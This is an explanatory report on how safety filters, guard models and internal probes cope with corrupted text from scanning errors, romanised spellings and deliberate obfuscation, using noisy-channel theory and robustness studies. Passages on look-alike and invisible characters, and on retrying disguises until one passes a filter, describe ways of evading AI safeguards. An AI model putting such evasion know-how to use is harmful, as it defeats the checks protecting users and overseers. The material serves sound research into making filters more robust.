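# Safety filters on corrupted text: scanning errors, transliteration and deliberate obfuscation

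## What is a safety filter, and how does its input get corrupted?

A safety filter is an automatic system that flags, blocks or removes text it rates as harmful, such as threats, hate speech or instructions for making a weapon. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. Most filters now also contain a harm classifier, a model that scores or labels a text by how harmful it is. Developers mostly build and test harm classifiers on clean text, with standard spelling in the usual script. Much of the text that reaches a working filter is different, because scanning software misreads letters, people type Hindi in the Latin alphabet, and some people deliberately alter words to get past the filter.

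### Where filters work

Many developers filter the text used to train a language model so that the model does not learn from the worst of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of freely downloadable models, describes a filter with two steps. The filter first checks each document for blocked terms such as "pathogen". Documents that contain two or more of these terms go to a small classifier, and those that score above a set threshold are removed from the training data. The classifier used little computation, an estimated 0.83% of the amount used for training. However, if a scanning error misspelt every blocked term in a document, that document would never reach the classifier.

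*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, describes a blunter rule that scores every document and discards the 5% in each language with the highest toxicity scores. The rule discards the same number of documents whatever the quality of the text, so if noise raised the scores of harmless pages, the filter would discard those pages and keep more toxic ones.

Web pages make up most training data, but scanned books and newspapers are also important, especially to developers who want to avoid copyrighted text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with Common Corpus, a public-domain collection of texts mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Much of it was produced by optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of pages into text. The team ran an automatic corrector on the scanned portions, but some errors remained.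 An existing classifier built for modern web text did badly on this collection. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words like "fear" and "army". The team therefore trained its own classifier, which grades a text from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm.

Online platforms filter users' posts, which are short and informal, full of slang, emoji and code words, and can be in any language. Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so machines have to do most of the checking. Meta's older systems covered around 80 languages. The newer ones cover the languages of 98% of people online, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). People used to handle many of the cases that needed a second look,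 but by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026).

The newest use of safety filters is in AI systems themselves. A guard model is a harm classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that checks what goes into an assistant and what comes out. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers, some of them small specialised classifiers and others general-purpose models instructed to judge the text. The best of both kinds detected 93–96% of plainly harmful requests and answers. An input guard receives whatever the user types. If the assistant can use tools or look things up, the guard's input also includes web pages, documents and tool results that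 the user never wrote (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). An output guard receives the assistant's answer, which normally has standard spelling. Corruption is therefore mainly a problem on the input side, though a user can ask for an answer in another spelling or script.

Similar classifiers are used in all of these places, but the time they have to run differs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, gives the example of a developer who runs a small guard model on live traffic and a much larger one offline to clean data. A live guard has to keep up with the conversation. The one that Lenin and colleagues built scores an answer while the assistant is still producing it, at 0.37 milliseconds per word fragment. Any repair to the text before classification has to fit within the time available. A filter for training data can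 take longer per document, although it has far more documents to get through.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A harm score is typically a number between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold, and the filter flags every text that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a post at 0.62 gets flagged and a post at 0.48 goes through. The choice of threshold is often not very deliberate. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for training data and of guard models, used the default thresholds of two widely used classifiers. Some filters use more elaborate rules. The guard that Lenin and colleagues built stops an answer when one fragment scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, because a single lower threshold would react to isolated spikes.

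For years, many researchers and platforms used Perspective API, a free Google service that rated how toxic a comment was. The service will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so experiments that relied on it will be hard to repeat.

A filter can go wrong by passing a harmful text or by flagging a harmless one. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that the filter passes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

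| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The FNR is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the FPR is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Even with these fairly low error rates, only 90 of the 585 flagged posts are harmful, about 15%. Harmless posts are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of harmful posts that the filter catches. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, notes that precision on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face. The study therefore recalculates precision for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of texts are harmful.

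On real platforms harm can be rarer still. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. The same report gives a precision of around 91% for Facebook, which means that roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake. This is different from an FPR of 9%, which would mean that 9% of all harmless content was removed. Mistaken removals are a much smaller share of everything people post. Meta reported that in one quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. But 0.1% of 200 billion items is 200 million, so a rate below that limit could still mean a great many mistakes.

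Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but raises the FNR, so two filters with different thresholds are hard to compare. A common solution is to fix the FPR and compare the share of harmful texts each filter flags. For an FPR of at most 5% on 1,000 harmless texts, evaluators find the lowest threshold that flags no more than 50 of them. They then apply that threshold to the harmful texts. The share it flags is the true positive rate at a fixed FPR. The true positive rate, also called recall, is 100% minus the FNR.

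A filter can have a good summary score and still miss many harmful items when false alarms are capped. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a report by the developers of the Iris guard model, sets each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, Iris catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. A competing model, GLM, has the second-best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on responses, but catches only 48.3% of the harmful ones. The developers were testing their own product, but the gap between GLM's two results is still a reason not to rely on F1 alone.

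Many deployed filters need a false positive rate (FPR) well under 5%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that the required rate is often below 1%, and tests how models perform at such low rates when they reason in writing before giving a verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at an FPR of 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

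A threshold that gives an FPR of 5% on clean text may not give 5% on scanned text, because scanning errors may raise or lower the scores of harmless pages. An experiment that keeps the old threshold shows how a filter already in use would perform on corrupted text. An experiment that sets a new threshold on corrupted text shows whether the classifier can still separate harmful text from harmless text. The two experiments can give quite different results.

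### What an error costs

In training data, a false positive usually removes one document out of hundreds of millions, and nobody notices. The loss matters more where text is scarce. Arnett and colleagues warn that an unsuitable filter may throw away large amounts of historical text, of which there is already little. They found one word from a popular blocklist many times in a set of old newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or some other animal. A single false negative in training data probably matters little too. Errors that all go the same way are more dangerous, for instance if a filter passed nearly all the harmful text that came from a scanner.

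On a platform, each false positive affects a person. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a count of wrongly removed items, which the company tracks because such mistakes "erode trust and create frustration". Timing can make an error more harmful. Wallace reports that in October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Meta eventually blamed its network security systems, but a text filter error at the same moment would have done similar damage. A false negative leaves a threat or a slur where its target can read it.

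A guard model's two kinds of error can do very different amounts of harm. Flagging 10% of harmless questions gives millions of users a worse service, but passing the wrong question about a pathogen could be far worse. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and accepted a high number of false positives. To reduce the effect on users, it sent blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In August 2026, it reported about 85% fewer of these diversions in its tests after retraining the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The same loss of accuracy on corrupted text could therefore be a nuisance in one filter and a serious safety risk in another.

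### How text gets corrupted

Scanning is the oldest of the three sources. In many typefaces "rn" looks like "m", so OCR software may turn the inoffensive "burn" into the mildly rude "bum". An ordinary spelling checker will not catch the error, because "bum" is also a word. Scanning errors mostly affect filters for training data, though people also give AI assistants scanned letters and photographed pages.

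Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. Hindi normally uses the Devanagari script, in which the word for "good" is अच्छा. In chats and comments, people often type this word in Latin letters, as "accha", "acha", "achha" or "achchha". None of these is a mistake, since everyday romanised Hindi has no single standard spelling. The text counts as corrupted only in relation to a classifier trained on Devanagari or on just one of the spellings. Such writing is common in posts and prompts, often with English words mixed in.

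Obfuscation is deliberate corruption, in which someone alters characters so that a filter misjudges a text that people can still read. One method is to use look-alike characters, as in the word "gаrden", which is printed here with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one. The two letters look the same on most screens, but a computer stores the Latin letter as number 97 and the Cyrillic letter as number 1072, so a plain search for "garden" will not find the altered word. Most obfuscation is encountered by platforms and input guards, and Waibl and colleagues include several forms of it among the 13 attack techniques in their benchmark. Scanning errors occur without regard to any filter, whereas a person who obfuscates can keep trying until something gets through.

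The character error rate (CER) is the usual measure of how damaged a text is. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the correct text into the damaged one, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Turning "burn" into "bum" takes one substitution and one deletion, so the CER of that word is 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the other 1,996 characters on the page are right, the CER of the whole page is 0.1%.

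Small changes to a text can affect a classifier's output partly because of how the classifier splits up the text. Most language models use subword tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "garden" is often a single token, but an altered version may break into several fragments that rarely occur together.

There are two main ways to handle corrupted text. A correction-first pipeline cleans the text before classifying it, which takes extra time and can introduce new errors, such as changing a genuine "bum" to "burn". Noise-aware training skips the cleaning and trains the classifier on corrupted examples, which helps only if they resemble the corruption in the text it later classifies. Does corruption make filters fail, and where it does, does either method fix them?

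## How can text corruption be described as a noisy channel?

The noisy channel is a simple model that covers scanning errors, romanised spellings and disguised words. Someone intends a text x, something alters it, and the filter receives a text y. The channel is a set of probabilities P(y|x), each giving the chance that the filter receives y when the intended text was x. If scanning software reads the printed word "burn" as "bum" 2% of the time, then P("bum"|"burn") is 0.02. Researchers call an estimate of these probabilities an error model.

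### From Shannon to spelling correction

The noisy-channel model comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which distinguishes noise from distortion. Distortion changes a given signal the same way every time, so a receiver can undo it exactly, provided that no two signals come out identical. Noise involves chance, so the same signal can arrive in different forms and the receiver cannot always tell which signal was sent.

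Equivocation is Shannon's term for the uncertainty about a message that remains after it is received. It can be larger than the error rate suggests. If a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong, only about 10 digits a second are wrong, but the receiver loses 81 bits of information a second because it doesn't know which digits are wrong. Similarly, a safety filter that receives the word "bum" can't tell from that word alone whether the original was "bum" or a misread "burn".

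Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, treated typing as a channel. The typist knows which word x to type, but some noise creeps in and the word y appears. Their program took words that a spelling checker had rejected and looked for the likeliest intended word, which is the x with the highest P(x|y). This probability is hard to estimate directly, since most individual misspellings are rare. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of quantities that are easier to estimate:

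P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y)

P(y) is the same for every candidate word x, so it does not affect the ranking. The decoder therefore chooses the x that maximises P(y|x) P(x). P(x), the prior, is the probability of the word before the typo is considered. P(y|x) comes from the error model and is higher for words that are easily mistyped as y.

The program's hardest example was the typo "acress". In the news reports that Kernighan and colleagues used, "across" was about six times as common as "actress". However, writers were about 13 times as likely to drop the "t" from a "ct" as to type "e" for an "o". The program therefore gave "actress" a probability of 37% and "across" 18%. Its top choice was "acres", at 45%, because the writer could have added an extra "s" in either of two places. The sentence was about a versatile performer, so "actress" was probably right. The program missed this because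 its prior was based only on each word's overall frequency, not on the rest of the sentence.

Kernighan and colleagues also tested how much each factor contributed. They took 332 typos that each had two possible corrections and compared the program's choices with those of three human judges. The program agreed with the majority in 87% of cases. Without the prior it agreed in 80%, and without the error model in 77%. The judges, who could see a line or two of context, each agreed with the majority in at least 97% of cases.

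*An Improved Error Model for Noisy Channel Spelling Correction* (Brill and Moore, 2000) introduced an error model that learns edits between groups of letters, such as "ph" to "f", and accounts for where in the word they occur. For example, people often write "reluctent" for "reluctant" but rarely "entler" for "antler". On common misspellings, the share of words that the program got right with its first choice rose from 89.5% to 95.0%. When Brill and Moore added a language model, which predicts each word from the words before it, to both the old and the new error model, the new one still made about 74% fewer mistakes, so a better prior had not made up for a crude error model. Today's language models supply a far stronger prior, and the gap may well be smaller now.

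Kolak and Resnik applied the same approach to OCR in 2002. In *Machine Transliteration* (1997), Knight and Graehl had linked several channels in a chain to recover English words from katakana, the script used to write foreign words in Japanese. Their chain runs from an English word to its pronunciation, then to Japanese sounds, then to katakana, and finally to the text OCR software produces from the printed katakana. Each link has its own probabilities, and the decoder works backwards through all the links. A scanned letter in romanised Hindi also passes through more than one channel, first romanisation and then OCR.

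### Estimating the error model

To estimate P(y|x) for a scanner, researchers need OCR output paired with correct versions of the same passages. A program aligns each pair character by character, as it would to calculate the character error rate (CER), and counts how often each correct character appears opposite each observed one. In an invented example, the letter "e" occurs 10,000 times in the correct text, and the OCR output has "e" in 9,800 of those places, "c" in 120, "o" in 50 and nothing in 30. The estimate of P("c"|"e") is then 120 out of 10,000, or 1.2%. The full table, with a row for each correct character and a column for each observed one, is called a character confusion matrix. It includes an extra symbol for "nothing" to represent insertions and deletions.

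Correcting scanned pages by hand is slow, so researchers have found other ways to get pairs of corrupted and correct text. Knight and Graehl printed a file of 19,500 katakana characters and scanned the printouts, so they already had the correct text. For *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) turned 10 million sentences into images, using 90 fonts and random distortions, and ran the OCR engine Tesseract on them. Kernighan and colleagues worked without pairs. They first assumed that all errors were equally likely, had their program correct the typos in a year of news reports, counted the errors that these corrections implied, and repeated the process with the new counts.

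Another option is to skip the estimation and assume that every error is equally likely. *NAT*, an earlier paper by Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), describes a uniform matrix of this kind and one estimated from Tesseract's output. The uniform matrix has a single setting, the noise level. At a noise level of 10%, a letter has a 93.3% chance of staying as it is and a 3.3% chance each of disappearing or turning into another character. There is also a 3.3% chance of an extra character in each gap. With an alphabet of 80 characters, a capital "I" would have about a 0.04% chance of turning into "1" and the same chance of turning into "W".

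In the matrix estimated from Tesseract's output, the errors cluster on characters with similar shapes, such as "I" and "1", "$" and "5", or a comma and a full stop. The uniform matrix therefore underestimates the risk of corruption for words full of easily confused characters and overestimates it for words without any.

Even a carefully estimated matrix underestimates the probability of some errors if it treats characters one at a time. It can only represent "burn" turning into "bum" as two separate errors, in which the "r" disappears and the "n" becomes an "m". If the first has a probability of 0.5% and the second 1%, the matrix gives both together a probability of 0.005%. The real rate could easily be 2%, because "rn" looks like "m". Modeling edits between groups of letters, as Brill and Moore did for spelling, avoids this problem.

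### How many words survive?

A keyword filter needs the whole word to be intact. If each character goes wrong independently with probability p, a word of n letters survives with probability (1 − p)^n. For a six-letter word, this is 0.976^6, or about 0.86, at a character error rate (CER) of 2.4%, and 0.9^6, or about 0.53, at 10%. Modest character error rates can therefore damage a large share of words. When Namysl and colleagues corrupted three test sets with their Tesseract matrix, altering each character independently, a CER of about 9% left 36–41% of words wrong, which matches the formula for words of about five characters.

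The loss is greater for a filter that requires two blocked terms, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Suppose a document contains two eight-letter terms, once each. At a CER of 10%, each term survives with a probability of 0.43, so both survive only 19% of the time, and the document does not reach the classifier the other 81% of the time. If each term appears five times, at least one copy of each survives 88% of the time.

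However, this arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, and real scanning errors are not. Namysl and colleagues measured the share of wrong words in each sentence of Tesseract's output. Both the uniform matrix and the estimated one produced bell-shaped distributions, in which most sentences were damaged to a similar degree. The distribution for the real output followed Zipf's law, with few or no errors in many sentences and a long tail of badly damaged ones.

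The condition of a page affects everything printed on it. In the test sets that Namysl and colleagues made from one collection of news text, Tesseract 4 got 3.5% of words wrong when the images had speckled pixels, 14.9% when they were geometrically distorted, and 16.4% when they had both problems. Shannon's most general channel can represent this because it has states, each with its own error probabilities. For a scanner, the state could be the quality of the page. Namysl and colleagues instead replaced the matrix of error probabilities with a neural network that generates a corrupted version of a word or sentence, taking into account the characters it has already produced.

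Even at the same average CER, clustering the errors in some documents can greatly raise or lower the chance that a document escapes the filter. Suppose again that the average CER is 10%, but that 80% of documents have no errors and the other 20% have a CER of 50%. A six-letter word now survives about 80% of the time, compared with 53% when the errors were spread evenly. The document that mentions its two blocked terms once each escapes 20% of the time, down from 81%. If it mentions each term five times, it still escapes 20% of the time, compared with 12% when the errors were spread evenly, because a badly scanned document loses nearly every copy.

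### What would an ideal filter compute?

A filter receives y but needs to judge x. It usually cannot be certain what x was, so it should consider every possible x and weight each one by its probability:

P(harm|y) = Σ P(harm|x) P(x|y)

The sum runs over all texts x that could have produced y. P(x|y) comes from Bayes' rule, as in spelling correction, and P(harm|x) is the score that a good classifier would give the intended text. The formula assumes that once x is known, the corruption gives no further information about harm. This is reasonable for scanning errors, since a smudge does not change how harmful the intended text is.

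A correction-first pipeline approximates this sum. It finds the single likeliest text, call it x*, and uses P(harm|x*) as the score. Any other possible reading no longer counts, however likely it was. Suppose a scanned text contains the word "bum", in a sentence where "burn" would be a threat and "bum" a mild insult. All the numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Intended word x | Prior in this context, P(x) | Channel, P("bum"\|x) | Product | Posterior, P(x\|"bum") | Harm, P(harm\|x) |
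|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| burn | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000400 | 0.457 | 0.9 |
| bum | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.000475 | 0.543 | 0.2 |

The posteriors are the two products divided by their total, 0.000875. "Bum" is slightly more likely, at 0.543, so a corrector leaves the text alone and the classifier gives it a score of 0.2. The full sum is 0.457 × 0.9 + 0.543 × 0.2, or 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the ideal filter flags the text and the correction-first pipeline passes it. The corrector picks the better guess, but the classifier receives only the text, without the probabilities that show how close the decision was.

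This also means that a small change in a prior can cause a large change in the pipeline's score. If the prior for "burn" were 0.03 instead of 0.02, its posterior would rise to 0.558 and the corrector would change the word. The pipeline's score would then rise from 0.2 to 0.9, while the full sum would rise only from 0.52 to 0.59.

The pipeline's error, the difference between the two scores, is at most 1 − P(x*|y), the total probability of the readings that the corrector rejected. If the corrector gives its chosen reading a probability of 99%, and that probability is accurate, the harm score is off by at most 0.01. In the example the probability is only 54.3%, so the score could be off by as much as 0.457, and it is off by 0.32. Correction is therefore fairly safe where the context makes one reading very likely, and risky where two readings are about equally likely and only one of them is harmful.

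A filter can avoid relying on a single correction by keeping several candidates and adding up their scores. Namysl and colleagues point out that automatic correctors offer only one best guess for each word and have no information about the task that comes next. But a corrector can also give probabilities for several candidates, as the 1990 program did, and those probabilities matched fairly well how often the judges agreed with each candidate. Computing the full sum is usually impractical because the number of possible readings grows exponentially with sentence length. A 20-word sentence with two possible readings for each word has 2^20, or just over a million, possible readings. A filter could score only the best ten or so, but that would still take about ten runs of the classifier instead of one.

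Noise-aware training tries to learn the left side of the formula, P(harm|y), directly. Each corrupted training text keeps the label of the original. Namysl and colleagues assume that a label stays valid as long as people can still work out what the text said, which they put at a CER of up to about 20%. If the training noise matches the real channel, then out of 1,000 training examples in which the same sentence contains "bum", about 457 were originally "burn", and 411 of those are harmful. The other 543 were always "bum", and 109 of those are harmful. In total, 520 are harmful, so a well-trained classifier should give the sentence a score of about 0.52. It produces this score in one run, without guessing the intended word.

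However, if the training noise never turned "burn" into "bum", every "bum" in the training data would be genuine and the classifier would learn a score of 0.2. A uniform matrix has nearly the same effect because it makes that change extremely rare. A corrector depends on its error model in much the same way, but its developers can replace the corrector without retraining the classifier.

### Three channels compared

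OCR errors depend on fonts, ink and page quality rather than on the filter's verdict, and they affect harmful and harmless texts alike. A false negative rate measured on a representative sample of scanned text should therefore be about the same on more text from the same source. A different OCR engine or an older set of books is a new channel, so the rate has to be measured again.

Transliteration is more systematic. If everyone used one fixed, reversible table, transliteration would be distortion in Shannon's sense, and a program could undo it exactly. Informal romanisation has no such table. Writers mostly choose characters by sound but may also choose them by shape, according to *Comparative Error Analysis in Neural and Finite-state Models for Unsupervised Character-level Transduction* (2021). For example, Arabic speakers often type "3" for the letter ع, which looks like a mirrored 3.

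These regularities make the channel easier to learn. In *Phonetic and Visual Priors for Decipherment of Informal Romanization*, Ryskina, Gormley and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020) built a noisy-channel decoder for romanised Egyptian Arabic and Russian and trained it without paired examples. Prior information about which characters sound or look alike made the decoder substantially more accurate.

In transliteration, the hidden state of the channel is the writer. A person who types "accha" once will probably do so again, so the spellings within one message are far from independent. A filter that fails on one user's spelling habits may fail on most of what that user writes, even if it performs well on average across all users.

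Obfuscation differs from both because the person who alters the text wants the filter to fail. Suppose a harmful message has 1,000 altered versions that people can still read, and the filter catches 990 of them. For versions picked at random, the false negative rate is 1%. An obfuscator who knows which ten versions work succeeds every time. One who tries versions at random has about a 39% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts and about a 95% chance within 300. Other people can then copy the version that worked. The average over P(y|x) doesn't limit the obfuscator's success rate, which depends on the lowest score the filter gives any readable version. The CER is also a poor guide, because the version that gets through may differ from the original by a single character.

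Deliberate obfuscation also breaks two assumptions behind the ideal filter. The formula treats P(y|x) as fixed, but people change their disguises once the filter learns the old ones. The formula also treats corruption as giving no information about harm beyond the intended text, but disguising a word is itself a reason for suspicion. That evidence is far from conclusive, since people also disguise words for innocent reasons, such as to avoid being blocked when they quote an insult they received.

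Wu, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2018), in *Decipherment for Adversarial Offensive Language Detection*, argue that a spelling corrector trained on predictable errors is easy to defeat when users can keep trying. They treat disguised messages as the product of an unknown cipher. Their program estimates P(y|x) from the messages themselves, rather than in advance, by searching for the set of substitutions that best explains them as disguised English. This removes the need to predict each disguise, but the program still has to find a pattern in the text, so a sufficiently complex cipher would defeat it. Wu and colleagues expect such ciphers to be rare, because the intended readers probably couldn't read the message either.

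## Why do a few changed characters alter a filter's verdict?

One wrong letter can change a harm score greatly because a classifier doesn't start from letters as a person does. A person who sees "temprature" reads it as "temperature", but the missing "e" may leave the classifier with units that rarely appeared in its training data.

### From letters to tokens

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into subword tokens before a language model processes it. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of learned values. To build the vocabulary of tokens, developers usually start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text.

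"Temperature" is common enough to be one token in many vocabularies, while "temprature" might be split into "tem", "pr" and "ature". The model's learned values for "temperature" reflect the word's use in a huge number of sentences. The three fragments occur in many unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning of the misspelling from their combination and the surrounding text.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, studied an extreme case. They inserted a character that does not show on screen after every letter of a text, with this effect on the word "the" (each "?" is an invisible character):

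| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal "the" | the | 1 |
| "the" with invisible characters | t, ?, h, ?, e, ? | 6 |

The invisible characters were meant to stop people from pasting exam questions into chatbots, and they partly worked. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, solved 95.6% of a set of school maths problems without the characters and 57.5% with them.

Invisible characters split words and also add clutter. To measure the effect of splitting alone, Zhuo and colleagues left the text unchanged but fed it to the models with one token per character. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. A large model can apparently understand text split into single characters, at least in maths problems.

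A change can also produce the wrong token instead of fragments, as when OCR software turns "burn" into "bum". Some evidence suggests that misleading tokens reduce accuracy more than fragments do. In one variant of the experiment, the inserted characters were visible letters, which the tokeniser often merged with their neighbours, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%. The drop was much smaller when the team forced the tokeniser to keep every character separate.

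### When one word carries the evidence

A damaged word matters more when little else in the text points to harm. Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% probability of harm and higher values mean a higher probability. If a message's harmless words contribute −3 in total and its one threatening word contributes +5, the sum is +2, or an 88% probability of harm. If a typo makes the threatening word unrecognisable, the sum falls to −3, or 5%. A message with two such words would start at +7, and losing one would still leave the probability at 88%. Real classifiers do not simply add up words, but they have the same problem when a text contains only one sign of harm.

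*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) provides a rough test of this idea in an audit of decision models, language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay put typos into 20% of the longer words in three kinds of text and counted how often a small model with 0.8 billion parameters changed its decision. The model changed 3% of its decisions on emergency-room notes, which often listed several symptoms pointing to the same answer. It changed 17% on ordinary sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, and 28% on pairs designed to mislead models that rely on words the two sentences share.

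If harm classifiers behave similarly, random typos should be much less likely to change the verdict on a long post full of abuse than on a short one with a single slur. Someone who chooses which words to alter can target the ones the classifier relies on.

### What a typo does inside a model

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, traced the effect of ordinary typos inside language models. They focused on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state while it processes a message. Using a probe as a filter takes little extra computation because the model has to process the message anyway.

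At each token, the model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score. If an arrow of length R rotates by an angle θ, its tip moves by 2R sin(θ/2), and the largest possible change in the raw score is proportional to that distance. A 50° rotation moves the tip by 0.85R, while a 5° rotation moves it by 0.09R.

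David and colleagues took 100 prompts and replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. In all three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B), the state at the altered token rotated by 43–56° on average, while its length hardly changed. For comparison, the states at the end of two different prompts in Llama are 34.6° apart on average. These typos did not change the number of tokens in the word, so the rotation came from swapping one token for another. The team did not measure how far the state rotates when a typo splits a word into more tokens.

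About ten tokens after the typo, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size, and in Llama the remaining rotation was 3–5°. It probably faded because each later token also draws on all the intact words. A second typo roughly doubled the effect at later tokens.

Typos near the end of a message are therefore the most disruptive for a probe that reads the state at the last token. When the team changed "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", that state rotated by 44.2°, but Llama still answered "Paris" and remarked that the user probably meant France. Across 594 pairs of normal and altered prompts, another AI model judged that the request had been understood in the same way in 94.6% of cases. A probe can therefore misread a message that the model interprets correctly.

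David and colleagues measured the damage using a linear probe trained on Llama's state at the end of the user's message. Their 168,440 messages came from 29 datasets, and about a third were malicious: scams, unsafe requests, and attempts to override the model's instructions. They trained the probe on clean messages, then tested it on messages with an average of 3.3 characters altered, mostly near the end. The alterations were typos and mistakes in punctuation and capitalization.

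| | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught at an FPR of 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious messages caught at an FPR of 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The probe missed 26 of 1,000 malicious messages when they were clean and 146 when they were altered, but the AUC (area under the curve) barely changed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would underestimate the effect of typos.

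The changes in individual scores explain the difference. The median malicious message's score did not change, but scores for the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few messages therefore dropped from clearly malicious to doubtful or harmless. This hardly affects an average over all pairs but has a large effect at a strict threshold.

The team reset the threshold on the altered messages to keep the false positive rate at 1%, so an outdated threshold does not explain the result. A filter that kept its old threshold would probably also have flagged more harmless messages, because their scores rose slightly on average.

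### Probes that read more of the message

A more powerful classifier did not help. A small neural network that read the same final token lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. Probes that read more of the message did far better, as long as the errors were close together. The team also tried a much harsher test, with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe lost at an FPR of 1%:

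| What the probe reads | Few errors, mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, weighted by learned importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of a few bad ones, but when half the words are damaged, the average is distorted too. The two probes that can concentrate on the most informative tokens performed best under both kinds of noise. This matters for scanned text, where errors are often spread over a whole page.

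A developer who wants to keep the simple last-token probe has two options. One is to train it on altered messages. When David and colleagues added a random mixture of typos and slips to each training message, the probe caught 93.8% of altered malicious messages. This was still 3.7 points below its result on clean messages, but the altered training data had not harmed that result.

The other option relies on a typo's effect fading as more text follows. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the state at the end of it, and then removes the addition before the assistant answers. The probe, retrained at this later point, caught 99.3% of clean malicious messages and 98.7% of altered ones. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds for a single message and 71–135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Many guard models already read further instructions after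 the user's text, so they may have some of this protection by accident.

On unfamiliar data, the later reading point no longer reduced the loss from typos. When trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the one left out, the probe caught only 38.9% of clean malicious messages at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 47.2% with the later reading point. Typos lowered detection by 3.5 percentage points at the original reading point and 4.5 at the later one. The later point still gave the better result overall. The change of dataset reduced detection far more than typos had.

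All the probe tests used Llama-3.1-8B. The rotation and its decay appeared in all three models, so probes on the other two would likely also perform worse, but the size of the loss could be quite different.

### Thresholds that stop working

The probe lost accuracy even with a new threshold. Most working filters keep their old one, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) shows that a threshold chosen on clean text can easily fail. Brom and Li tested how well two decision models, Jev and Laya, recognise what people want, such as a weather forecast, from short commands to a voice assistant. The software acts on a model's answer when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and passes the other cases to a person. Brom and Li chose the threshold so that at least 95% of the answers acted upon should be right, with a safety margin for the limited sample size.

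They repeated this with many random samples of clean commands and counted how often the resulting threshold failed to meet its guarantee on other commands. The noisy commands had typos in 10% of their words, some words in the wrong order, and no capitals, punctuation or accents. Laya had extra training on clean examples of the task.

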